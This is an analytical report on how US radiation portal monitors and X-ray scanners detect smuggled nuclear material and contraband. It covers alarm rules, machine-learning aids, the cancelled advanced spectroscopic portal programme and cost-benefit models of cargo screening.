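The monitor first estimates how much radiation to expect with no cargo present by averaging the counts from just before a vehicle arrives. In *Radiation Portal Monitor Data File Format for Comprehensive Background Radiation Monitoring*, Bae, Enders and colleagues list rain, temperature, cosmic radiation, nearby X-ray scanners and faulty connections among the causes of drift in this background. Traditional data files cover only the periods when the monitor is active or occupied. Bae and colleagues propose logging the background around the clock and expect this to reduce false alarms by letting operators trace faults and adjust settings.

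Interference between X-ray scanners and portal monitors has also delayed the installation of new scanners. CBP bought 150 large cargo and vehicle scanners from 2020 through 2024 but had installed only 50 of them, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report* lists this interference as one reason. DHS factory-tested a remedy in December 2025 and planned to try it at a large south-western port by the end of 2026. GAO reports that CBP expects to start deploying the remedy in 2028 if it works.

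Once the monitor has a background estimate, it can apply a total-count rule, which triggers an alarm when the count exceeds the background by a set number of standard deviations. A second kind of rule uses the little energy information that plastic provides. The electronics sort pulses into two or more energy windows, and the software compares the ratio of counts between the windows with the same ratio in the background. *Data-based Considerations in Portal Radiation Monitoring of Cargo Vehicles* discusses both kinds of rule.

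The ratio helps because natural radioactivity in cargo has much the same energy profile as that in the road and surroundings. A load of tile raises the counts in all windows by about the same proportion, so the ratio stays almost unchanged. The figures below are invented and assume a background of 10,000 counts with a standard deviation of 100.

| | Lower window | Upper window | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
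| Background only | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 1.50 |
| Load of tile | 6,900 | 4,600 | 11,500 | 1.50 |
| Source with a different energy profile | 6,700 | 4,000 | 10,700 | 1.68 |

A total-count threshold of 10,300 flags both loads. If the port raises the threshold to 12,000 to reduce tile alarms, it flags neither. The ratio varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so an alarm set at 1.6 would nearly always flag the third load and almost never flag the tile. The ratio also changes less than the total when a truck blocks part of the natural background, because the truck reduces the counts in both windows.

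A ratio rule can't replace the total count entirely. Geelhood and colleagues advise investigating almost any intense source, whatever the energies of its radiation. A monitor can flag such sources by using a total-count rule with a high threshold alongside the ratio rule.

American officers must resolve every confirmed alarm in secondary inspection, according to DHS OIG. They use a handheld detector to identify the source, and at some sites a second portal monitor confirms the alarm first. Practice elsewhere varies. *Data Science in Support of Radiation Detection for Border Monitoring* (Hobbs, McBurney and Oliver, 2020) cites a study of maritime facilities in which some sent more than 90% of alarms to secondary inspection and others sent less than 1%. The nuisance alarm rate ranged from under 1% to over 10% of containers. A secondary inspection can take tens of minutes, and unpacking a container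 can take hours.

### Revised Operational Settings

For its first decade, the American fleet mostly ran on universal settings that emphasised the total count. In April 2014 CBP and the Pacific Northwest laboratory kept the existing panels but began to replace these settings with Revised Operational Settings, which rely more on the energy-sensitive rules and vary by monitor.

According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016), analysts at the laboratory studied each monitor's characteristics and the cargo that passed through it, then estimated the benefits of several possible settings. CBP, the agency that had to clear the alarms, considered these estimates and chose which trade-off to accept. Laboratory staff entered the chosen setting during the monitor's annual calibration.

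By January 2016 the new settings were in use at the 26 busiest seaports and 16 critical land crossings, and on all mobile monitors. Alarm rates had dropped by an average of 78% at the seaports and 44% at the land crossings, and the laboratory expected a drop of about 50% for mobile monitors. It estimated a total reduction of more than 230,000 alarms and 57,000 hours of processing time a year. CBP had redirected more than 88 officers to other work, worth over $10 million a year, and the laboratory expected to save another $55 million over ten years because ports would need fewer monitors to confirm alarms. Seventy percent of the sites using the settings reported that lighter congestion and better traffic flow had made them safer.

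Dividing 57,000 hours by 230,000 alarms gives about 15 minutes per alarm, which is plausible for a secondary inspection. The figure of 88 officers is harder to explain. It works out to only about 650 hours per officer, roughly a third of a working year, yet $10 million divided by 88 is about $114,000, which looks like the cost of employing an officer for a full year.

The 57,000 hours may measure how long vehicles waited. If about three officers attended each alarm, the time saved would be about 1,900 hours per officer. Alternatively, the 88 may be the number of officers needed to staff whole posts. A port has to keep officers at secondary inspection whether or not an alarm comes, so if fewer alarms allow it to close a post, it can free all the hours spent there, including idle ones. Staffing one post around the clock takes four or five people, so 88 officers would correspond to about 20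 posts. The laboratory did not say in its announcement which method it used. Another agency planning a similar change should therefore count the posts it could close, because saving 15 minutes on scattered alarms may not free any officers.

### Whether detection improved

The laboratory's announcement also says the monitors "now better detect radiological threats", but it gives no detection figures. The drop in alarms doesn't show whether detection improved, since a higher alarm threshold would also have reduced alarms.

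The best public evidence is the earlier test by Geelhood and colleagues, who compared the two kinds of rule on records of about 30,000 vehicles. Their method had three steps:

1. They ran each rule on the real traffic and calculated what share of vehicles would set it off at each threshold.
2. They set the two thresholds so that both rules had the same false positive rate.
3. They added the calculated signal of a threat source to some of the vehicle records, at random positions, and counted how often each rule raised an alarm.

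To limit nuisance alarms to the chosen rate, the total-count rule needed a threshold of 18.5 standard deviations, while the energy-based rule needed 4.5. For the strongest of four simulated sources, the total-count rule detected 23% and the energy-based rule 100%. For a source half as strong, the total-count rule detected almost none and the energy-based rule 91%.

This comparison is fair because it fixes the false positive rate, so the energy-based rule had a better ROC curve at that point and did not simply raise alarms more readily. However, the test used simulated sources and a simple total-count rule that made no allowance for the truck blocking background radiation. It also came a decade before the new settings, so it did not evaluate them.

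When the trade-off between detection and alarms improves, an agency can detect more threats or have fewer alarms. CBP clearly took a large part of the gain as fewer alarms. The settings it chose for each monitor determine whether any of the gain went to detection, and these are not public. The claim of better detection is plausible, but the published results don't establish it.

GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016) found that traffic at some busy ports was so heavy that even the upgraded monitors raised too many nuisance alarms for CBP to monitor lanes remotely. CBP wanted remote monitoring so that officers could do other work until an alarm came.

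### ERNIE: a learned second opinion

Energy-window rules use a few numbers that engineers chose in advance. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed a decision support tool, Enhanced Radiological Nuclear Inspection and Evaluation (ERNIE), that learns from many features of each scan. *User Interface Design and Development for the Enhanced Radiological Nuclear Inspection* (Dueno Ortiz, Jacomb-Hood and colleagues, 2013) describes how it works. The software takes measurements from a standard portal, which typically has four plastic detectors and sensors that register when a vehicle is present. It extracts features from these measurements, passes them to a machine-learning model and recommends an action to the officer. The screen shows the officer the alarm and plots of the scan. The team revised this interface at least 12 times in response to agencies' concerns.

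Three years later, ERNIE was collecting data silently at the port of Tacoma, without yet showing officers its advice, according to *Optimizing the Performance of Radionuclide Identification Software* (Fotion, 2016). A silent trial lets developers compare the software's output with what inspections find, at no risk to security. Measuring detection would still require simulated signals like those Geelhood and colleagues used. In April 2016, the director of DHS's nuclear detection office told the Senate that the next year's budget request included money for an operational assessment of a machine-learning algorithm for portal monitors (Gowadia, 2016).

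By 2022 CBP had installed ERNIE on at least 60 monitors at seaports, or about 5% of the fleet, and planned to extend it to land borders. CBP officials told GAO that the software had cut nuisance alarms tenfold at one port. The result came from live use, but from a single port, which may have been chosen because its cargo suited the software. The officials also gave no false positive rate before or after, so the savings in staff time are hard to judge. A tenfold cut from 5% of containers to 0.5% would free far more staff than one from 0.5% to 0.05%.

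GAO says ERNIE is meant to reduce nuisance alarms, simplify adjudication and increase sensitivity to threats, but reports results only for nuisance alarms. Independent evaluators would need to run ERNIE and the Revised Operational Settings on the same vehicle records, with the same simulated sources, to find out how much of the improvement comes from better discrimination between threats and harmless sources and how much from a higher alarm threshold.

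### Recognising cargo by its profile

ERNIE's developers had access to American port data, while Hobbs and colleagues tried a simpler approach on alarm records that the IAEA supplied from seaports in three countries. As a container passes through a portal, the monitor records a gamma count every 0.2 seconds, producing a profile of radiation along the container's length. Officials already check these profiles for sharp spikes, which can indicate a concentrated source. The researchers asked whether a profile's shape could also show the type of harmless cargo that had caused an alarm.

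Speed is the main obstacle, because containers took between 5.2 and 33.8 seconds to pass through, and the same load can produce a short, steep profile or a long, flat one. The researchers used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of two series to find their best match and is common in speech recognition. For example, a fast pass might give counts of 1, 5, 1 and a slow pass of the same load 1, 1, 5, 5, 1, 1. These look different when the readings are compared in order, but time warping pairs each fast reading with two slow ones, so the total difference is zero. The alignment must cover both series from start to finish and cannot go backwards. The total difference is divided by the number of steps in the alignment so that longer records are not penalised.

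In a trial with five alarms, three shipments of fertiliser differed from one another by 0.32 to 0.55, but from shipments of ceramics and clay by 1.23 to 1.50. The researchers then grouped larger sets of records using agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar ones. They analysed each lane separately because local conditions affect the counts, so the largest set contained only 153 of the 720 usable records. Under all three merging rules they tried, glazed ceramics, bathroom ceramics and fertiliser tended to form groups of their own.

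Hobbs and colleagues judged these groups by eye from tree diagrams and did not calculate an error rate, so the study has no false positive rate to compare with ERNIE's or any other method's. The labels came from shipping documents, which the method is supposed to check. All 720 alarms came from harmless cargo, so the study does not show how the method would treat a threat. The researchers call the study exploratory and want thousands of records, ideally with inspections to confirm the contents.

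They suggest using the profile cautiously. A container would go to secondary inspection if its profile resembled a different commodity from the one on the manifest. If the two agreed, an official would decide whether the match was strong enough to release the container. The second step saves time, but an error there could let a threat through. An agency could safely test the first step by using it to rank alarms for inspection while still inspecting all of them.

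### Classifiers and the missing threat data

Machine-learning classifiers need examples of threats to learn from, and portal records contain almost none. *Comparison of Supervised and Un-Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms for Threat Detection*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares two ways to address this shortage. In supervised learning, developers simulate threat signals and train a model to separate them from harmless traffic. In anomaly detection, the model learns only what ordinary traffic looks like and flags whatever differs from it.

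Supervised models have improved somewhat on hand-written rules such as total counts and energy windows, which the Los Alamos paper describes as relatively poor at detecting threats when false positives must be rare. But a model tested on signals from the same simulation used to train it can score well by learning that simulation's quirks, a problem researchers call an inverse crime. Its performance drops when real measurements, or even signals from another simulation, differ from the training data. The Los Alamos team therefore introduced such differences before comparing supervised models with hand-written rules, and repeated the comparison with detectors that measure energy more precisely than plastic ones.

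Anomaly detection doesn't require knowing in advance what a threat looks like, but it can also flag harmless cargo that is merely unusual. A port that receives its first shipments of a new kind of tile could get a run of alarms until the model has been trained on enough of them. If the model keeps learning from live traffic, it could also learn to classify a threat it once missed as normal.

Either approach is useful only if its false positive rate is very low. Hobbs and colleagues cite a US Department of Energy estimate that natural radioactivity sets off alarms on 1.66% of containers at seaports. At that rate, 20 million containers a year would produce 332,000 nuisance alarms. A classifier that cut the rate to 0.1% would still leave 20,000, which would take officers 5,000 hours at 15 minutes each. A useful evaluation therefore reports the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate that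 a port could handle.

### Help for the officer who clears the alarm

Agencies can also make each alarm quicker to resolve. The IAEA's Tool for Radiation Alarm and Commodity Evaluation (TRACE), a mobile app launched in 2017, lists naturally radioactive goods and the radionuclides found in each. During a secondary inspection, an officer takes a reading with a handheld detector, looks up the commodity on the manifest and checks whether the reading matches the radionuclides listed for it. If the manifest lists ceramics and the detector finds the radionuclides that ceramics usually contain, the ceramics probably caused the alarm.

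The tool suits officers who rarely see such cargo and have no specialist at hand. It does not reduce the number of alarms, and the officer still does the matching and makes the decision. A match shows that the declared goods could account for the reading, but not that the container holds nothing else. Hobbs and colleagues note that handheld detectors can also fail to register the low activity of some natural materials. The officer then has no reading to look up.

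Researchers have begun to study how officers make these decisions. Kuhn, Peña and colleagues (2023), in *Operationally Focused Data Analytics for Optimizing Radiation Portal Monitor–Based Nuclear Smuggling Detection*, analysed sensor data and operators' entries from more than 15 foreign ports, airports and border crossings that use American-supplied monitors. They aim to check how well each site works and to improve training. Such records could reveal a site where operators dismiss nearly every alarm within seconds, which a count of alarms alone would not show.

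### Replacing the monitors

DHS once expected to replace all its radiation portal monitors at the end of their estimated 13-year life. By 2016, studies had found that the monitors could last until at least 2030 with maintenance and spare parts. DHS then planned to buy 150 to 250 new monitors for the busiest ports, mainly to reduce nuisance alarms. Its analysis suggested that the new monitors could produce up to 99% fewer nuisance alarms than the old ones, which would be enough to allow remote operation.

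CBP officials told GAO that the new monitors had higher nuisance alarm rates in tests than the old ones. In February 2020, CBP and DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD), which was buying the monitors, had formally agreed to accept a rate nearly double that of the existing fleet. The new units met this requirement in October 2021, so they passed their test but missed the programme's original goal of reducing nuisance alarms. New settings and software had meanwhile improved the old fleet, making it harder for the new monitors to outperform.

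CBP estimated that the higher rate would add 30 to 40 minutes of secondary scanning per monitor per day. For the 216 monitors in the plan, this adds up to between 39,000 and 53,000 hours a year, which would cancel most of the 57,000 hours that the Revised Operational Settings had saved nationwide.

The two offices disagreed about the cause. CBP officials believed that the specification had raised the nuisance alarm rate and slowed testing by covering threats they considered improbable. CWMD officials replied that the technical grounds for the requirements dated from 2015, that CBP had signed the document and that the requirements had not caused the delays. CBP's explanation is plausible, since a monitor that must react to a wider range of signals will tend to react to more harmless cargo. Whether the extra coverage is worthwhile depends on how common those threats are, which is unknown. Both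 offices hoped that machine learning would lower the nuisance alarm rate after installation, but neither knew how long this would take.

In a second phase, Sandia and Pacific Northwest national laboratories wrote a blueprint for a redesigned, modular monitor under a programme called Radiation Portal Technology Enhancement and Replacement (RAPTER). Sandia's *Redesigning radiation monitors at U.S. ports* explains that the blueprint specifies how the parts connect, so that DHS could replace a detector or an alarm algorithm without replacing the rest. The monitors would also check their own condition and collect data for developing better algorithms. Sandia built a prototype, which the laboratories tested at Pacific Northwest. The design was meant to eventually replace more than 1,400 monitors.

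DHS has since stopped this work. HSToday's *DHS CWMD Suspends Radiation Portal Technology Enhancement and Replacement (RAPTER) Program* carried the notice to industry, and GAO reports that CWMD reassessed its strategy and decided not to pursue the second phase. DHS is still buying new monitors under the first phase and trying to lower their nuisance alarm rate. For fiscal year 2026, it requested $13.9 million for replacements at busy ports, according to CT Strategies' *The Trade Perspective*.

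The April 2026 budget request would also move the programme from CWMD to CBP. If Congress agrees, CBP, whose officers clear the alarms, will also buy the monitors. CT Strategies, a trade consultancy, reports that the request includes $21 million for a limited number of monitors and for installing rail monitors that DHS had already bought. According to DHS's budget overview, CWMD's remaining functions, including policy and research, would go to a new office in the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

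## The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal and the cost of each kind of error

Between 2005 and 2011, DHS first tried to replace its plastic portal monitors with a detector called the advanced spectroscopic portal (ASP). An ASP measures gamma-ray energies precisely enough to identify the radioactive material. Its developers hoped it could clear a load of tile by itself and send only suspicious cargo to secondary inspection. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) puts the planned cost at $2 billion to $3 billion, enough to replace many of CBP's portal monitors and handheld detectors.

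Over ten years, an ASP would cost about $1.2 million to buy and run, compared with $600,000 for a plastic monitor, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011). DHS therefore had to show that the ASP made fewer errors and that avoiding those errors was worth the extra money.

### The condition Congress set

The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO), the part of DHS that ran the programme, awarded contracts in July 2006. In a small trial the year before, monitors of this type had detected threats no better than the existing ones, though they raised fewer nuisance alarms. Congress, worried about performance and cost, barred full-scale purchase until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified a "significant increase in operational effectiveness".

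DHS defined that phrase in July 2008. In first-stage screening, the ASP had to detect nuclear weapons material at least as well as existing equipment when the material was alone, and better when naturally radioactive cargo was also present. It had to match existing equipment at detecting medical and industrial sources, and send at least 80% fewer trucks to secondary inspection when natural radioactivity was the only source. In secondary inspection, it had to misidentify weapons material at most half as often as handheld detectors did, and clear harmless trucks faster.

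In 2009 GAO objected that these criteria required only a marginal improvement in detecting certain weapons materials, although DNDO considered poor detection of those materials a key weakness of the old monitors. DNDO had also not finished fine-tuning the old monitors, so the ASP was being compared with equipment that could still improve. The Revised Operational Settings, applied to the old panels, later cut alarms at the busiest seaports by nearly the 80% required of the ASP.

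### What the tests could show

DNDO began testing the ASPs in Nevada in February 2007. In September, GAO told Congress that DNDO had run practice tests with almost all the materials used in the formal tests, and had let the contractors use the results to adjust their systems. A contractor who knows the test objects can tune the software to recognise them, so good results give little information about how well the system recognises other objects.

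The number of test runs was also small. Satellite Today's *GAO Shipping Port Nuclear Weapon Detectors May Not Be Reliable* (2008) quotes GAO's example of an ASP that correctly identifies a material in all five of its runs. Five successes show with high confidence only that the true success rate is at least about 60%, because a detector with a 60% rate would succeed five times in a row about 8% of the time. Showing a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence would take about 50 straight successes, and the result would apply only to that material in that cargo arrangement. DHS strongly disagreed with GAO's report and rejected two of its three recommendations.

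In 2008, DNDO improved its methods by making each source progressively harder to detect until the monitors could no longer find it, which showed where each detector failed. The National Research Council's committee considered these tests more rigorous but noted that they covered only a few of the possible combinations of threat, cargo and surroundings. It recommended alternating between simulation and testing. Engineers would build a computer model of the source, cargo and detector, correct it against physical tests, and use it to choose the most informative tests to run next. Once validated, the model could predict performance for untested combinations. GAO reported in 2009 that DNDO officials believed their other tests were sufficient and did not plan to complete their simulations before certification.

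DNDO then averaged all the runs for each source into one score. The committee used fictional data to show why this is misleading. The table below adapts its example, with conditions ordered from easiest to hardest.

| Test condition | Runs | ASP success rate | Handheld success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 6 | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 6 | 100% | 33% |
| 5 | 9 | 67% | 0% |
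| 6 | 9 | 33% | 0% |
| 7 | 9 | 0% | 0% |

The ASP scored 65% across all 51 runs, and the handheld detector scored 35%. If each condition counts equally, the scores become 71% and 43%, so they depend partly on how many runs the testers did in each condition. The ASP's advantage was zero in three conditions and 67 percentage points in two others. Neither pair of scores predicts performance at a port, because the ASP's average advantage there would depend on how often smugglers used each condition. An independent review team at DHS made the same criticism of averages across different threat objects, and added that the weights needed for a meaningful average would be very hard to determine.

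### Three field tests

CBP tested the ASP on real traffic at two land crossings and two seaports. In the first trial, in early 2009, the ASP sent more trucks to secondary inspection than the old monitors did, and CBP stopped the trial after about two weeks. DNDO fixed the excess referrals by raising the alarm thresholds in the software, which may have reduced the ASP's ability to detect threats.

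In the second trial, that summer, the ASP sent about 70% fewer trucks to secondary inspection than the old monitors, short of the required 80%. Most of the trucks it sent had set off false alarms for nuclear weapons material, so officers had to search them thoroughly. These searches could cancel out the time saved. For example, if 100 trucks set off the old monitors and each takes 15 minutes to clear, officers spend 1,500 minutes. If the ASP flags only 30 of those trucks, 15 of them for supposed weapons material, and the other 15 still take 15 minutes each, officers spend more time in total once each thorough search takes over 85 minutes. GAO also warned that repeated false alarms for weapons material could make officers sceptical of later ones.

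The ASP also shut down during this trial without alerting the officer. CBP was running its old monitors alongside, but in normal use the officer would have let unscanned cargo through.

DNDO gave up on using the ASP for first-stage screening in February 2010. Its acting director said the ASP had met the criteria for secondary inspection by wide margins, and that using it only there would cost about $350 million. In the third trial, late that year, the ASP failed six of CBP's ten field criteria. It sometimes failed to start in the morning or to run for a full day, and it raised so many false alarms that traffic backed up and CBP had to suspend testing.

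DHS cancelled the programme in October 2011. One of the main reasons was that trucks would have to average 2 miles an hour through the ASP in secondary inspection, which CBP officials considered impossible to enforce. DNDO could not give GAO any analysis to support this, and its acting director later testified that the speed was workable at truck weigh stations. DNDO installed five of the existing ASPs at weigh stations to collect data.

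### The cheaper alternative

Some of the ASP's advantage over handheld detectors came from its software. At the National Research Council committee's suggestion, DNDO sent Sandia National Laboratories the raw data that CBP officers had collected with handheld detectors during the 2008 tests. Sandia's analysis software greatly improved the handheld detectors' results. In some cases they were better than the ASP's, though mostly by less than the margin of error, and in others they were worse. DHS already owned the software, and a handheld detector cost about $27,000 over ten years.

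DNDO had argued that handheld detectors were unsuitable for checking containers from outside because officers can't easily tell where to hold them and can't reach some places, whereas a portal covers the whole container. The committee accepted this argument and agreed that officers had probably scanned more carefully in the tests than they would at a busy port. But the ASP was also tested under ideal conditions, with trucks passing one at a time at the correct speed. The committee concluded that DNDO should have included the improved handheld detector in its cost-benefit analysis, even if DNDO ultimately rejected that option.

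### Break-even analysis

DNDO's draft cost-benefit analysis had to deal with an unknown base rate. Break-even analysis handles this by calculating how likely an attack must be for the system to pay for itself. Officials then only have to judge whether the true probability is above or below that figure.

Let K be the system's extra cost per year, after subtracting any savings from fewer false positives. Let D be the increase in the share of weapons detected, S the chance that an undetected weapon leads to a successful attack, and L the loss from that attack. The system pays if the yearly probability of an attempt is greater than

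**K / (D × S × L)**.

Suppose that new monitors cost an extra $150 million a year and prevent 200,000 false positives, each of which costs $250 in officers' time and delay. They save $50 million, so the net cost, K, is $100 million. If detection rises by 5 percentage points, half of undetected weapons work and an attack costs $100 billion, the break-even probability is $100 million divided by $2.5 billion, or 4% a year.

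| Change to the example | Break-even probability of an attempt per year |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Detection rises by 1 point instead of 5 | 20% |
| An attack costs $1 trillion | 0.4% |
| A false positive costs $500 | 2% |
| A false positive costs $750 | 0% (the savings cover the whole cost) |
| Detection does not rise | No probability is high enough |

Changing any one of these inputs can greatly change the answer. DNDO varied only the probability of an attempt and used a single estimate of the damage. The committee asked for several scenarios with different weapons and cities. It also criticised DNDO for reporting three significant figures when the inputs justified one at most.

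DNDO had also given no weight to plutonium, because both systems detected it equally well. Leaving it out exaggerates the ASP's benefit. Suppose that 95% of attempts involve a material that both systems detect equally well, and the ASP is 20 points better on the other 5%. Overall detection rises by only 1 point. In the example above, using 20 points instead of 1 would make the break-even probability 1% a year instead of 20%.

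### A model that favoured the ASP

Bakir and von Winterfeldt (2011), in *Is Better Nuclear Weapon Detection Capability Justified?*, compared five options, from buying no more monitors to using ASPs everywhere. They added up the expected costs of equipment, false positives and attacks over ten years. The cheapest option, at $19.25 billion, was to use plastic monitors for first-stage screening and ASPs for secondary inspection. Buying no more monitors had an expected cost of $24.22 billion.

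These totals are mostly expected losses from attacks. The researchers assumed a 20% chance of an attempt within ten years if DHS bought no more monitors, and a 25% chance that the attempt would involve a nuclear weapon. They estimated the economic damage from a nuclear attack at $2 trillion and added 150,000 deaths valued at $5 million each. They described their detection rates as rough judgements based on expert opinion.

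The researchers also had to guess the deterrence figures, acknowledging that there was no way to estimate the real effect. They assumed that new plastic monitors would reduce attempts by 10% and ASPs in secondary inspection by 15%. The recommendation depends on this five-point difference. Their inputs imply a cost of about $19.7 billion for buying only plastic monitors. If the ASPs deterred no more attempts than the plastic monitors but still detected more weapons, the cost of the recommended option would rise above that, to about $20.2 billion. Plastic monitors were also the better option in the researchers' own check, which removed the ASP's advantages in both detection and deterrence.

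The researchers assumed that 2.5% of 20.4 million containers a year would cause false positives, at $150 each, for a total of about $77 million a year. The $150 represents a one-in-ten chance of a $1,500 physical examination. It excludes the cost of delay and of the officer's time when a check with a handheld detector clears the container. The researchers knew of no published study of the average cost of a false positive.

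Ignoring delay is reasonable only while queues are short. Bakir and von Winterfeldt limited the false positive rate to 8% in their calculations because port simulations by Bakshi and colleagues suggested that almost every container would be delayed once inspections reached 8% or 9%. The cost of one more false positive therefore depends on how many there already are. Under Bakir and von Winterfeldt's other assumptions, the reduction in false positives justified using ASPs everywhere only if more than 6.5% of containers caused a false positive and each false positive cost more than $850.

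### Does screening pay at all?

In *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?*, Merrick and McLay (2010) questioned the value of even the original plastic monitors. They considered a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, and put the damage at $40 billion. They assumed a 10% chance of an attempt in ten years, equivalent to about one threat per 2 billion containers, and a 50% chance that an undetected threat would lead to an attack. A scan cost $6, detected 80% of threats and raised alarms on 2.5% of harmless containers. An inspection cost $600, including the cost of delay, and found 90% of threats.

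Without screening, the expected loss from an attack is $10 per container. After an alarm, the probability of a threat is still only about 1 in 60 million, so the expected loss is about $320. Since an inspection costs $600, ignoring the alarm is the cheapest response. If alarms are ignored, the $6 scan prevents nothing and raises the expected cost per container from $10 to $16.

Deterrence can reverse this result. If attempts would be at least 60% more common without screening, the expected loss without it rises to at least $16, and screening is worthwhile. Merrick and McLay did not try to estimate the effect, so officials need only decide whether it is at least 60%. However, the calculation assumes that alarms nobody investigates still deter attackers.

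In practice, CBP requires officers to resolve every alarm. The first two rows below are Merrick and McLay's results, and the others apply their inputs to different policies. The fourth row uses Bakir and von Winterfeldt's $150 cost for a false positive. The last row assumes a monitor that raises an alarm on only 1% of naturally radioactive loads, instead of 80%.

| Policy | Scan | False positives | Expected attack loss | Total per container |
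|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | $0 | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Scan, ignore alarms | $6 | $0 | $10.00 | $16.00 |
| Scan, inspect every alarm at $600 | $6 | $15.00 | $2.80 | $23.80 |
| Scan, inspect every alarm at $150 | $6 | $3.75 | $2.80 | $12.55 |
| Monitor with few nuisance alarms, inspections at $600 | $6 | $0.19 | $2.80 | $8.99 |

To justify the present policy, attempts would have to be about 2.4 times as common without screening if each inspection costs $600, but only about 1.3 times as common if it costs $150. The result therefore depends as much on the assumed cost of a false positive as on how much screening is assumed to deter terrorists.

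Merrick and McLay also examined the monitor in the last row, which resembles what the ASP promised, and concluded that it would not change the decision, but this conclusion comes from a calculation error. They treated a container as equally likely to cause an attack whether it had been searched unsuccessfully or not searched at all, which makes inspection look almost useless. With their inputs, an alarm from this monitor represents an expected loss of about $25,600, so a $600 inspection is worthwhile. Screening would then be the cheapest option even without deterrence, provided a scan cost less than about $7. They cite a later GAO estimate of $3.1 billion for ten years of equipment, which works out to about $15 per container. At that price, even this monitor would need some deterrent effect to pay for itself.

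### Attackers who adapt

These models treat an attack as a chance event whose probability changes with screening. Game-theoretic models instead assume that attackers observe the defences and choose the best response. *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers* (Wein, Wilkins and colleagues, 2006) models a game in which the US government first chooses an inspection policy and terrorists then choose how to get round it. The government looks for the policy with the highest detection rate against the terrorists' best response, within limits on its budget and on queues at ports.

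The researchers estimated that the policy in use at the time, which mostly tested only containers ATS had flagged, would detect a shielded weapon about 10% of the time. Spending more on scanners could not raise this figure, because containers ATS had cleared never reached the scanners. The estimate comes almost entirely from two assumptions, a 5% chance that someone would notice a tampered seal and a 5% chance that ATS would flag the container, which together give 9.75%. The researchers chose these figures somewhat arbitrarily but believed the figures were more likely too high than too low. The estimate also predates the near-universal use of portal monitors at US seaports.

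Reaching at least 90% detection would require testing containers that ATS classed as trusted and opening any that scanners could not penetrate. Wein and colleagues put the cost at roughly $2 billion a year at American ports or $11 billion overseas, mostly for labour. They still favoured testing overseas, because a weapon found at an American port could already be close enough to its target to explode there. Their model limits delay instead of assigning it a cost, since a waiting container ship costs tens of thousands of dollars an hour.

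Attackers can also cancel the benefit of a better monitor by switching routes. Suppose that inspectors detect half of the weapons sent through seaports and half of those sent by another route, and that new monitors raise detection at seaports to 90%. If attackers keep using both routes equally, overall detection rises from 50% to 70%. If they all switch to the other route, it stays at 50%, and D in the break-even formula is zero. In its June 2010 testimony *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, GAO made the related criticism that the ASP programme had concentrated on ports that already had detectors and had drawn DNDO's attention away from gaps elsewhere.

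The defender gains more if attackers give up altogether. In a simple model, an attacker gains V from success and loses R if caught, so the attacker gives up once the chance of detection exceeds V / (V + R). If V is ten times R, detection must exceed 91%. If the threat of retaliation makes R equal to V, 50% is enough. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* uses a fuller model based on public data and similarly concludes that inspecting only some containers may be enough if the defender can credibly threaten severe retaliation, but that deterrence otherwise probably requires inspecting all of them. Testing a monitor cannot measure V or R, because they depend on the attackers' motives.

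## Software that reads X-ray images of trucks, cars and trains

Radiation monitors detect only radioactive material, so they cannot find drugs, guns or people hidden in a trailer. For these, customs agencies use non-intrusive inspection, which means scanning a vehicle or container with X-rays or gamma rays without opening it. Each scan produces an image that someone has to examine.

That is manageable while an agency scans only a small share of its traffic, but Congress has told CBP to plan to scan every car, truck and freight train that enters the United States by land. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) reports 98.4 million passenger vehicles and 13 million commercial vehicles in fiscal year 2024, or about 305,000 a day. CBP wants software to help read the images. Unlike nuclear weapons, drugs are found often enough to give developers some real examples.

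### What a scan shows

Most vehicle scanners send X-rays from a source on one side of the lane, through the vehicle, to detectors on the other side. Each pixel records the share of the beam that got through along one line. That share depends on all the material along the line, so a thin steel plate and a thick stack of paper can produce the same shade of grey.

Some machines measure the X-rays that pass through a vehicle, and others measure backscatter, the X-rays that bounce back towards the source. GAO explains that the first method shows dense objects such as steel clearly, while backscatter is better at showing organic materials such as drugs and explosives. Many scanners combine the two.

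In either kind of image, an officer looks for anomalies, such as a solid patch where the vehicle should be hollow. This takes practice, because engines, axles and cargo overlap in the image and loads vary in appearance.

### How software reads the image

The most direct method is to train a model to recognise particular items. People draw boxes around the guns or drug packages in a large set of scans, and training adjusts the model's internal values until the boxes it predicts match theirs. The model then predicts boxes on new scans and gives each a score, and the screen displays those that score above a threshold. Such a model can find only items that resemble the labelled examples.

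A second method compares the scan with a reference image of a normal vehicle of the same type. If 40% of the beam gets through a certain point in the floor of an empty trailer, but only 20% gets through the same point in the trailer being checked, something there has absorbed half of the X-rays that would normally get through. After identifying the type of vehicle and lining up the two images, the software divides the new image by the reference image, pixel by pixel, which removes the trailer's own structure and leaves the extra material. The result is approximate because real beams mix X-rays of different energies.

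*Development and Deploying Algorithms and Data for CBP* (Forrest, 2023) describes work at Sandia National Laboratories on finding earlier cargo scans that resemble a new one. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and images with similar numbers tend to look alike. If a load declared as bottled water looks more like past loads of machine parts, the software can flag it for an officer. Sandia also combines the results of several models, so a mistake by one doesn't necessarily decide the outcome.

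Some systems display the final score as a percentage, which is easy to mistake for the probability that a vehicle carries contraband. If developers train a model on scans of which half contain contraband, a score of 90% is the correct probability only where half of all vehicles carry it. Where one in 1,000 does, the same score implies a probability of about 0.9%.

### Too few examples and too many scanners

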